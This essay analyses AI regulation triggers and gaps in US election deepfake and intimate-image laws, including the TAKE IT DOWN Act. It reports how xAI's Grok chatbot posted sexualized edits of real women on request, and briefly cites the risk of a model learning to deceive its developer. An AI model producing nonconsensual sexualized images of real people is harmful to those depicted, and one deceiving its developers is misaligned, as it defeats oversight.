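# AI rules that list prohibited uses: what deepfake laws left uncovered and what that means for frontier models

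## What an AI rule can target: a use, a capability or a company

Anyone drafting a law on artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide what will trigger it, and many legislatures have chosen particular uses. American laws on deepfakes (realistic synthetic or altered audio, images or video of real people) mostly work this way. They apply to a fake video of a candidate shortly before an election, a faked nude image, or an automated phone call in a cloned voice. They may not cover a deepfake that causes harm in another way.

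Lawmakers face the same choice over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can list the uses they consider dangerous, or they can set requirements for the model or the company that builds it, regardless of how the model is used. The deepfake laws show how listing uses has worked in practice, but understanding them requires some terms, most of them from ordinary law.

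### Kinds of trigger

A use-based rule applies only when someone uses AI for a named purpose or in a named setting. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) cites San Francisco and Boston, which barred public authorities from using facial recognition for law enforcement. The technology stayed legal, and the bans never covered unlocking your own phone by face.

A capability-based rule applies to a system because of what it can do, however it is used. For example, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities" as a model "with systemic risk", even if customers use it only to draft emails. A capability threshold is the level of tested ability at which duties begin. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a model's score on tests of its ability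 to find software vulnerabilities. Companies have gone further with this idea than governments. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework in which reaching a capability threshold triggers stronger security and deployment controls.

Testing for dangerous ability is difficult, so regulators have often used training compute as a stand-in. A compute threshold is the number of operations (FLOP) used in training at which duties begin. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, regardless of what the model can do. Article 51 of the EU AI Act considers both compute and capability. It presumes that any model above a compute threshold has high impact capabilities, and it also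 lets the Commission designate models below the threshold.

A developer-based trigger applies duties to a company because of its size or spending rather than because of any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research towards broadly capable AI. They cite finance as a precedent, since its products change quickly and many of its rules depend on an institution's size.

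Real statutes combine these targets. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained (or started training) a model above the compute threshold and has revenue above a set amount. Such a company must publish a framework that describes, among other things, the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, so a model's tested abilities affect what the company does next.

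### Elements and narrow reading

Whatever its trigger, a statute has elements, the conditions that someone must prove before the law applies. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element. If an election deepfake law has the elements "candidate" and "within 90 days of an election", the law does not cover a fake released 91 days before the election, however much harm it does.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *McBoyle v. United States* (1931) illustrates the mechanism, though it doesn't involve computers. McBoyle was sentenced to three years in prison and fined $2,000 for transporting an airplane from Illinois to Oklahoma when he knew it was stolen. The federal statute punished anyone who knowingly transported a stolen motor vehicle across state lines, so the Court had to decide whether an airplane was a "motor vehicle".

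Congress had defined motor vehicles with a list of automobiles, trucks, wagons and motorcycles, followed by a catch-all clause, which extends a list to unlisted cases that share a stated feature. This one covered "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An airplane is self-propelled and does not run on rails, but the Court still reversed the conviction. Justice Holmes wrote that "vehicle" in everyday speech suggests something that moves on land, especially after a list of cars and trucks. Airplanes were well known when Congress passed the Act in 1919, yet nobody had mentioned them in the committee reports or the debates. Congress would very likely have chosen broader words if it had thought of aircraft, but this did not help the government, because the law had to give people "fair warning", in language they would understand, of what it prohibited.

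The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) describes the canons modern courts use for this kind of reasoning. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, to protect fair warning and due process. Another canon holds that naming one thing implies excluding others, so a statute that lists specific grounds for liability probably does not create liability on other grounds. A third lets courts use the neighbouring words in a list to limit a broad one, roughly as happened with the catch-all clause in McBoyle's case. Text and context can rebut all of these presumptions, and lenity applies only when the other tools of interpretation leave a real ambiguity.

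American courts can strike down a criminal law for vagueness, which limits how broadly a legislature can write one. Schuett cites a 1926 Supreme Court decision that a statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning. A drafter who wants to make some misuse of AI a crime therefore has to be specific enough to survive a challenge, even though specific wording misses cases.

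### Under-inclusion, over-inclusion and Schuett's proposal

Narrowing a rule so that it no longer covers cases outside its purpose (over-inclusion) tends to make it miss cases within that purpose (under-inclusion). *US States Struggle to Define "Deepfakes" and Related Terms* (Williams, 2024) gives an example from intimate-image law. California and Minnesota require a deepfake to be realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. This requirement excludes obvious parodies, but it may also deny a remedy to victims of fakes that are crude or labeled as fake.

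When a law applies to "AI", that word is also one of its elements, and Schuett argues that it is a bad one. The paper, which first appeared in 2019 and was later revised to cover the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, tests definitions of AI against six requirements for legal definitions and finds that most fall short. A definition based on machines that achieve goals covers game-playing programs that no one needs to regulate. Read literally, it also excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because such a car does not achieve its goals. Although courts have coped with imprecise words before, Schuett replies that vagueness is a matter of degree, that "AI" is among the vaguest terms, and that leaving the definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem.

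Schuett proposes that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and define a rule's scope by the causes of that risk: the technique ("how it is made"), the application ("what it is used for") and the capability ("what it can do"). Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is a technique; facial recognition is an application; the power to move physical objects is a capability. The scheme leaves out the company because Schuett sets aside the question of who should bear the duties. Schuett admits that the following verdicts are subjective.

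| Does a definition of this kind meet the requirement? | "AI" | Technique | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids over-inclusion | No | No | Yes | No |
| Avoids under-inclusion | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible as technology changes | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

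The application column corresponds to use-based rules. It is the only column with a "Yes" for avoiding over-inclusion. Its weaknesses are under-inclusion, which no column avoids, and flexibility, because new applications will almost certainly emerge.

The "Yes" looks generous, though, because a list of uses avoids over-inclusion only if the items on it are narrow. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have regulated AI systems that make decisions with a material effect on access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar things. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill defined "decision" so broadly that a business advertising a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement.

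Schuett prefers combining the categories to picking one, and offers a sample rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (training on labelled examples). As the paper claims, the combination reduces over-inclusion and adds precision. But it also has two drawbacks that the paper doesn't discuss. Each extra element is one more thing to prove, and the sample rule would not cover a police force whose system was trained by another method.

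### Two meanings of "capability"

Most of Schuett's examples of capabilities are ordinary ones, such as moving an object or making a decision without a human. In this sense a capability is just what a tool does, and voice cloning is one that needs little computing power. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, describe a voice-cloning model small enough to run in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Their company, Zyphra, has released the model's weights, which are the numbers, produced by training, that anyone needs to run it.

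People who write about frontier models usually use "capability" to mean a dangerous ability that appears first in the strongest systems. The standard example is finding and exploiting software flaws. The legislative findings in SB 53 mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Such abilities come in degrees and may be detectable only through careful testing. Schuett rated capability favourably on precision on the grounds that many capabilities are binary, since a machine either can manipulate its surroundings or cannot. That reasoning does not obviously apply to skill at hacking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes more generally that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds draw a sharp line.

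What deepfake laws can teach us about regulating frontier models depends on this difference. A compute threshold or a revenue test aimed at the frontier would miss a voice cloner that fits on a phone, and a ban on calls in cloned voices would do nothing about a model that can break into a hospital's network. So when a deepfake law misses a harm, that doesn't show that a capability threshold would have caught it. Nor would a successful deepfake law show that a list of prohibited uses can contain dangerous capabilities at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that some of the risks there, such as a model that learns to deceive its developer, may arise during training, before anyone uses the model.

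SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in the future. A capability that requires one of the world's largest models today may later be available in ordinary tools, and a rule that applies only to the largest developers would then not cover it.

### Three kinds of gap

A person can suffer real harm from a deepfake and get nothing from the law for quite different reasons.

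A scope gap is a harm that a law's elements do not cover. When Williams surveyed state laws in September 2024, Texas defined a deepfake as a video. If someone had turned a woman's profile photo into an explicit still image, she would therefore probably have had legal recourse in California but not in Texas.

A remedy gap exists when the law prohibits a harm but gives the victim no useful claim or court order. If posting a deepfake of a woman is a crime that only a prosecutor can pursue, a court may fine the man who posted it, but she still cannot sue him for damages or get an order to take it down.

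An enforcement gap exists when a harm is unlawful but nobody can find, reach or convict the person responsible. An anonymous account run from another country is the obvious example.

A harm that falls outside one statute can still be illegal under general law, meaning law that applies with or without AI, such as the law on fraud, harassment, defamation and identity theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that many foreseeable misuses of AI, including identity fraud, are already illegal. McBoyle's airplane fell outside the federal Act, but stealing an airplane was still theft under state law. Likewise, prosecutors may already be able to charge as fraud a harm that a deepfake statute misses.

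The three gaps need different fixes. A legislature can close a scope gap by changing "video" to "image, audio or video". That amendment would not give victims a right to sue or help police reach the person behind an anonymous account abroad.

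## Election deepfake laws

Political deepfakes were one of the first uses of AI that American states tried to regulate. California and Texas passed laws in 2019, and most other states with such laws adopted them in 2024 or later. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 such states in June 2026, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Federal law does not yet regulate political deepfake ads, as the law firm Wiley notes in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

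In 28 of the 31 states, the law requires disclosure, so a campaign may run a fake of its opponent if a label tells viewers that AI made or altered it. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit some election deepfakes even with a label. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also counts 31 states but lists Oregon as a fourth with a prohibition. Oregon appears to belong with the disclosure states, because a memo for the Montana Legislature summarises its 2024 law as a disclaimer requirement for campaign ads made with synthetic media. The Maryland, Minnesota and Texas statutes contain no general exception for labelled fakes.

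Many of these laws apply only near an election. In January 2026, Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* found that more than half of the 28 states with a law limited it to a set period. The usual period is the 90 days before the vote, according to MultiState.

### Four statutes, element by element

The table compares four texts: the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, section 255.004 of the Texas Legislature's *Election Code*, the Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law* (2026), and the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 459* (2026). Maryland's governor approved the *Election Law* text in May, and the Louisiana bill became law in June.

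| Element | Minnesota | Texas | Maryland | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person depicted | Any individual, without consent | Any real person | Any person | A candidate, or an elected official subject to recall |
| Kind of message | Video, sound, image or photograph | Video only | Image, audio or video | Print, digital or broadcast message that seeks votes |
| Conduct | Disseminating the fake | Creating it and causing its publication | Creating, using or disseminating it | Making the message, or having it made, without an AI disclosure |
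| Period | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or once absentee voting has started | Within 30 days of an election | None | None |
| Intent | To injure a candidate or influence the result | The same, plus intent to deceive | To influence voters or petition signers, or misstate facts about voting | For the criminal penalty, to injure a reputation or deceive a voter |
| Exemptions | Broadcasters that federal law obliges to air a candidate's ad | None | Satire, parody, some news outlets and broadcasters, online services immune under federal law | Media companies with no control over the ad |
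| Usual maximum penalty | 90 days in jail and $1,000 | Class A misdemeanor | 5 years and $5,000 | 2 years and $2,000 |

The Texas law applies only when the same person creates the video and causes its publication, so someone who finds a stranger's fake and posts it a week before the election has probably committed no offence under this section. Louisiana's rule similarly applies to whoever makes the message. A Louisiana Legislature digest records that House amendments moved the duty there from people who distribute or transmit paid announcements. Minnesota and Maryland both cover people who only share a fake. The Texas definition also excludes photographs and sound recordings, so it would not cover a robocall like the one that imitated President Biden's voice in 2024.

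Louisiana's law covers a message only if it falsely appears both to be an authentic record of a candidate's speech or conduct and to replace another individual's likeness with the candidate's. A face swap meets both requirements. A video generated from scratch may not, because it contains no other person for the candidate to replace. A prosecutor could reply that the law also covers material that AI "created", and that the legislature's findings mention deception by a candidate's "image, likeness, or voice". But a defendant could invoke the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor. Phelps Dunbar's *Louisiana Targets AI Use in Political Communications and Digital Content* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, omits the replacement requirement, which suggests that the legislature may not have meant to add it.

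Minnesota's 2023 election deepfake law covered the 90 days before an election. A 2024 amendment replaced that period with the 90 days before a nominating convention and the time after absentee voting starts. Read literally, the amended law does not cover a fake released after the convention but before absentee voting starts.

Maryland's Act has no time limit, but unlike the others, it requires that the deepfake cause, or its maker intend, "harm to a voter, potential voter, or petition". The Act does not define that harm. If misleading a voter about a candidate is enough, the requirement adds little. Otherwise, a deepfake that only misrepresents a candidate may be lawful in Maryland, even though the state appears on every list of states that prohibit election deepfakes. According to the Kansas Press Association's article, which supports this narrower reading, misleading voters about a candidate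 does not automatically violate the Act.

### Fakes that test the elements

Louisiana's House Bill 459 has a scope gap because it borrows its definition of "candidate" from state campaign finance law, which excludes candidates for federal office. An AI video in which a Louisiana candidate for Congress confesses to taking a bribe therefore needs no label. AAF Shreveport-Bossier, an advertising trade group, traces the bill to a backlash against unlabelled fakes in the state's recent Republican primary for the U.S. Senate. If that account is right, the law does not cover the kind of race that prompted it. Minnesota's definition of "candidate" expressly includes federal office. According to Phelps Dunbar, another Louisiana act passed in 2026, on campaign calls that imitate a public figure's voice, covers elected federal officials.

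In November 2025, the campaign of Representative Mike Collins released a deepfake video of Senator Jon Ossoff mocking farmers and defending a government shutdown (Intelligibberish, *Deepfakes Flood the 2026 Midterms as Federal Regulators Sit Paralyzed*, 2026). Ossoff had said none of it. Georgia had no election deepfake law, and a bill that had passed both chambers failed in January 2026 (Public Citizen, *Tracker*). The usual kind of law would not have helped Ossoff either, mainly because it applies only in a set period before an election, often 90 days. The campaign released the video about a year before the general election, roughly nine months before a 90-day period would have begun. The video also carried a small on-screen notice that AI had generated it, which might have satisfied a disclosure law even within that period.

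Maryland's law comes closest to covering the Ossoff video because it has no window and no exception for labeled fakes, although a prosecutor would have to prove harm to a voter, which the law does not define. The windows in Minnesota and Texas apply to when someone distributes a fake, not when they make it, so a campaign that made a video a year early could still break the law by publishing it again in the final month.

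Goldberg (2025), in *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details*, defends short pre-election windows, arguing that journalists have time to correct a fake that appears months before a vote. The argument is plausible for a U.S. Senate race but weaker for a school board race, since Goldberg acknowledges that many local races get little or no news coverage.

A fake may also depict someone who is not on the ballot, such as a retiring governor whose party wants to keep the office. The Minnesota, Texas and Maryland laws cover fakes of any person, but the maker's intent must connect the fake to an election. The governor's retirement makes no difference if the maker wanted to damage the party's nominee. If the maker only wanted to humiliate the governor, the three statutes probably don't apply, though the governor could still sue for defamation. In Louisiana, the result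 depends on whether "subject to recall" includes any official whom voters could remove before the end of a term, or only one who already faces a recall attempt.

Labels cause problems even in states that prohibit election deepfakes. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted an AI-generated video in which a likeness of Vice President Kamala Harris said things she never said. Kohls labelled it "PARODY" and added a notice about digital editing. Elon Musk shared the video on X without saying that it was a parody or that it had been digitally edited, and Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, shared Musk's post.

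Kohls and Franson then sued to stop Minnesota from enforcing its law. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), Chief Judge Colloton wrote for the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the labelled video was not a "deep fake" under the statute because the label told viewers not to take the video's statements as fact. Franson's unlabelled repost arguably was one. The state's lawyers had argued that no reasonable person would believe the video, but there was evidence that a governor and a U.S. senator had found it realistic.

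So a parody label can take a video outside Minnesota's law even though the law has no exception for labels or parody. Defendants could try the same argument in Maryland, where the law covers only fakes that an ordinary person would think genuine, and in Texas, where the maker must intend to deceive. It is less clear that a small "made with AI" notice would be enough, since AI can also illustrate real events. Labels can also get separated from videos. When it asked for a rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents Kohls and Franson, pointed out that the parody label was in the video's title, not in the video itself.

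Even when a fake meets every element of a law, its target may not get help in time, and covering more kinds of deepfake would not fix this. Minnesota lets the depicted person or an injured candidate ask a court for an order against the person spreading the fake. Wiley notes that in Maryland only the state can enforce the law, and the Texas section creates a crime without giving candidates a claim of their own. Even where candidates can sue, Goldberg writes, a campaign needs an order within days because voters keep watching the fake in the meantime, but it may need evidence that the two sides have not yet exchanged to prove what the defendant knew or intended.

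### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms were the first in which most states had election deepfake laws. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI during the election cycle, backed by nearly $80 million in spending. About seven in ten did not disclose the use of AI, according to a Kansas Press Association article.

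Wesleyan counted any ad made partly with AI, whether or not it impersonated anyone, so the undisclosed share is not a rate of lawbreaking. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* mentions videos of Spencer Pratt saving Los Angeles as Batman alongside a fake of Representative Thomas Massie in a "throuple" with two Democratic colleagues. Few viewers would mistake the Batman videos for a record of real events, so a typical deepfake law would not apply to them. Other ads may have run in states without a law or outside the period the law covered. A count of ads also does not measure how many voters were misled, and it would miss a video like Kohls's, which spread through reposts. Estimating compliance would require checking each ad against the law of the state where it ran, and the published totals are not based on such a check.

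Labels have mixed effects when campaigns use them. In two experiments reported in 2025, with 7,579 American participants, warning labels on misleading AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the posts' claims. But labels that only identified the content as AI-generated did little to change people's willingness to share or engage with it.

### The free-speech rulings

Courts have blocked several of these laws. The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, even when it is false, unless it falls into a narrow category such as defamation or fraud. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its topic, which means the government must show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest.

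California's AB 2839 prohibited realistic fakes that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, along with some fakes of election officials and voting equipment. Anyone who received such a fake could sue for damages. Kohls challenged the law the day the governor signed it in September 2024. Two weeks later, Judge John Mendez blocked most of it, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025, he struck down the whole law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025).

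Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but the law failed because it restricted speech based on topic, viewpoint and speaker. It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. It also let candidates post fakes of themselves, and broadcasters air deceptive content, if they attached a disclaimer, while it barred other speakers.

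California compared the law to defamation and fraud, but Mendez found that it went further than either. It covered fakes that were only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, including harm to something as indefinite as "electoral prospects", and it did not require that anyone had relied on the fake or suffered an injury. Mendez also held the law unconstitutionally vague. California's own lawyers could not say whether Kohls's video violated it, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* page.

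California's AB 2839 did exempt satire, but only if it carried a disclaimer in a prescribed format. When Mendez first blocked the law, one of the problems he found was that this requirement compelled speech. Wiley therefore oversimplifies the California case when it attributes the defeats there and in Hawaii to a failure to exempt satire.

A companion law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to block or label deceptive election content. In August 2025, Mendez ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state law. He did not rule on the free-speech claims. The order, as Ballotpedia quotes it, bars enforcement only against X and the video platform Rumble, but its reasoning would apply to any similar service. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed briefs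 on the two laws by March 2026. MultiState still listed both as blocked that summer. These rulings did not address AB 2355, a less demanding California statute that requires political committees to label their AI-generated ads.

Hawaii's law, Act 191, applied from February of each election year until the general election. It covered anyone who recklessly distributed a realistic fake in a political advertisement, disregarding the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. Labelling the fake was a defence, but a label on a video had to stay visible throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text, and an altered recording also needed a citation to the original. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* that the Act discriminated by content and speaker and was therefore subject to strict scrutiny. The Act failed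 that test, and *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the judge permanently blocked it. Public Citizen's June 2026 tracker lists it as struck down.

Hawaii had argued that the Act did not cover satire because no reasonable viewer would believe it. The court disagreed because readers had mistaken stories by The Babylon Bee, a satirical site and one of the plaintiffs, for real news. The Eighth Circuit's approach was somewhat different. It relied on a visible parody label to find that Kohls's video fell outside Minnesota's law, whereas the Hawaii plaintiffs did not intend to use the disclaimer the Act required.

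Minnesota's law remains in force, but no court has decided whether it is constitutional. The Eighth Circuit refused to block it in February 2026 because Franson, a challenger who had voted for the law as a legislator, waited sixteen months before asking for an order to block it. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* page (2024, since updated), the court then denied a rehearing, and the case is on hold for possible coordination with X's challenge to the law.

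In December 2025 a federal judge rejected X's Section 230 claim against Minnesota's deepfake law because X had no evidence that it was likely to violate the law. The statute requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, and MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X's lawyer admitted the company had not shown that it spreads deepfakes with that intent. Because of that requirement, the law probably does not cover a platform that carries a fake without such intent. The judge also dismissed X's Fourteenth Amendment claim, according to FindLaw, which leaves the free-speech challenge undecided.

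### Drafting choices and constitutional limits

Many of the gaps described above came from how the laws were drafted, not from the First Amendment. Texas could cover photographs and audio, though a 2025 bill to extend its law to images, sound recordings and text failed. Louisiana could cover federal candidates and delete its face-swap test. Mendez's reasons for striking down AB 2839 were unrelated to its coverage of audio as well as video or to which offices candidates were seeking.

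Free-speech law better explains why these laws require that a fake be realistic and that its maker or distributor have some guilty state of mind, and why they exempt satire and news. It also explains some of the caution in legislatures. Goldberg reports that Louisiana's governor vetoed two election deepfake bills in 2024 over free-speech concerns. Similar concerns probably explain the preference for labels over bans, although the Hawaii ruling makes it doubtful that any label rule is safe merely because it stops short of a ban.

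Making a law narrower does not always protect it from a challenge. A law limited to deepfakes about candidates and elections regulates speech by topic, which is enough to trigger strict scrutiny. Narrowing it further to fakes that harm a candidate adds viewpoint discrimination, which Mendez found in California's AB 2839. Mendez also considered whether part of that law could survive alone and found the remaining parts underinclusive. A use-based rule about speech can therefore fail both for covering too much protected expression and for singling out some of it. Minnesota's intent element is more even-handed, because a fake meant to help a candidate also "influences" the result, but it still ties the law to the subject of elections.

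Time limits in election deepfake laws are partly a legal precaution and partly a policy choice. California argued that AB 2839's limits helped make it narrow enough to be constitutional. Goldberg was unconvinced because the law could apply from 120 days before an election until 60 days after it, and with primaries and special elections those periods could cover almost a whole year. Goldberg recommends 60 days. Texas uses 30, and the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 401*, a 2025 bill to remove that limit, failed. In August 2026 a Utah senator proposed a ban covering the 45 days before a convention, primary or general election (Balderree, 2026, *Prohibiting AI Election Interference*). A shorter period probably makes a law easier to defend in court, but the Ossoff video first appeared outside all of these periods.

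## Intimate-image laws

Intimate-image laws depend mostly on what a picture shows, whereas election deepfake laws depend heavily on timing and intent. Intimate-image laws also deal with a far more common kind of deepfake. *Sexually explicit deepfakes and the criminal law in NSW* (Gotsis, 2025), a research paper for the parliament of New South Wales in Australia, reports that 98% of the 95,820 deepfake videos online in 2023 were sexually explicit. Most of the people in them are women.

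According to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), by August 2025 every U.S. state had some law against sharing intimate images without consent, but many of those laws did not cover images made with software. The federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* does cover them. It passed the House 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers

The Act makes it a crime to use an online service to "knowingly publish" certain intimate images. It sets separate offenses for real images and fakes, but both use the term "intimate visual depiction", which Congress took from *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, a 2022 section of the U.S. Code. An image qualifies if it shows an identifiable person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or an uncovered female nipple after puberty. It also qualifies if it shows sexual fluids on or coming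 from the person's body, or the person engaging in "sexually explicit conduct".

A "digital forgery" is an intimate visual depiction that someone made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The person shown must be identifiable by face, likeness or some other recognizable feature, such as a birthmark. Consent must be voluntary, and agreeing to an image's creation does not count as agreeing to its publication.

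When the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that publishing it caused harm or was intended to cause it. When it shows a minor, they must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors.

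Since May 19, 2026, the Act has also required "covered platforms" to act on reports from people whose intimate images were published without their consent. The platform must take down the reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Covered platforms are public websites and apps that mainly host user content, plus sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. Email and broadband providers are exempt.

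| | Crime of publishing a forgery of an adult | Removal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Any person | Covered platforms |
| Image | An intimate visual depiction that looks real | An intimate visual depiction |
| Consent | None to publication | None to publication, which the person reporting must believe in good faith |
| Harm | Intended or actual | Not an element |
| Matters of public concern | Excluded | No exclusion |
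| Consequence | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both | Penalties through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the Act's removal duty may cover more than its criminal offense. For instance, a platform may have to remove a fake too crude to support a prosecution. The duty also makes it easy to take down lawful material. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) notes that American copyright law lets the accused answer a takedown notice and penalizes frivolous notices, while this Act does neither and shields platforms that remove too much in good faith.

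### The Grok images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, severely tested the Act's definitions before the removal duty began. xAI also owns the social network X, where users could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to edit it, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. Musk promoted the editing feature on Christmas Eve 2025, and within days users were asking Grok to undress women in photos.

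Grok would not show people fully naked, but it would dress women in string or dental floss, according to Padilla in *Will Musk's Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images*. One user asked for "a very transparent mini-bikini", and others asked for sexual poses. Hendrix (2026) reports in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* that Reuters counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis during one ten-minute period and found that Grok complied with about a fifth of them.

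The best-known estimates of how many sexualized images Grok posted come from Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article. Using data from a company that collects posts on X, they found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and one to classify the image as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

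The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images. It classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images as sexualized and scaled up to an estimated total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The count includes men and children, which partly explains why it is higher. The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children is rougher because it rests on 101 images in the sample. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2025) found people in minimal attire in 53% of another 20,000 Grok images from December 25 to January 1, an earlier, partly overlapping period.

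These totals do not measure how many images broke the law. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear and did not examine the prompts or original photos or determine whether the people shown had consented. Some users asked for pictures of themselves, and Musk shared one of himself in a bikini.

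X restricted image generation to paying users on January 8 and said the following week that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual images in private.

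### Whether a bikini image counts

Several lawyers concluded that many of these images fell outside the Act. In CyberScoop's *Elon Musk is playing with fire*, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that a nude may be an intimate visual depiction but "someone in a bikini may not be". Amy Mushahwar, a privacy lawyer, said the definitions "are not favorable" to the situation on X. In an interview with Molander in *Undressing the Law*, Alexandra Yelderman, a law professor at Chicago-Kent, read the Act the same way.

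The Act's ban on digital forgeries covers only intimate images, because Congress defined a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. A picture that isn't intimate in the statutory sense falls outside the ban, however realistic it is. Women shown in bikinis or lingerie therefore can't rely on the ban instead, as CyberScoop suggests they could.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who studies AI-generated sexual imagery, disagrees at least in part, and told Padilla that many of the skimpier bikini pictures could be illegal. The article gives no legal argument for this view, but the statute offers some support.

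A prosecutor could argue that a nipple visible through transparent clothing is "uncovered", though the dictionary meaning of the word would favor the defendant. The definition also covers sexual fluid on "any part of the body". Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions a picture of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini with white fluid on her head. The bikini would not matter if a jury accepted that the picture showed semen.

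The broadest argument relies on the phrase "sexually explicit conduct". The 2022 statute takes its definition from federal law against child sexual abuse material, which includes the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area. In 1994 Congress declared that such exhibition is "not limited to nude exhibitions". A picture of a woman in a few strings with her legs spread might therefore qualify even though the strings cover her.

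This argument has weaknesses. Congress made the 1994 declaration about statutes that protect children, and courts may hesitate to extend it to adults, since sexual images of clothed adults are usually protected speech. The 2022 text also contains a drafting error, because "sexually explicit conduct" is listed last among ways to display or transfer sexual fluids, where it makes no grammatical sense. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* treats such conduct as covered in its own right, as Congress surely intended, but a defendant could still invoke the rule of lenity.

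An ordinary bikini edit, with opaque fabric and an unremarkable pose, is probably outside the Act on either view. This gap in scope probably applies to a large share of what Grok posted. The more extreme pictures may or may not fall within the Act.

Even a clearly nude fake from Grok might raise a dispute about realism. Grok's account posted the images in reply to visible requests, so anyone who saw the thread knew they were fake. Similarly, a parody label took the Kamala Harris video outside Minnesota's election law because it told viewers the video was fake. The Act's test is probably better read as covering only how the image itself looks, because "viewed as a whole" describes the depiction and not the page around it, but the text does not specify how to treat a fake that carries a label.

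Pfefferkorn advised requesting removal anyway, since platforms have a reason to take down doubtful images: to avoid FTC penalties. A woman shown in a bikini picture may therefore get it removed even if nobody could be prosecuted for it. In January 2026, however, the removal duty was still four months from taking effect.

### Making, showing and threatening

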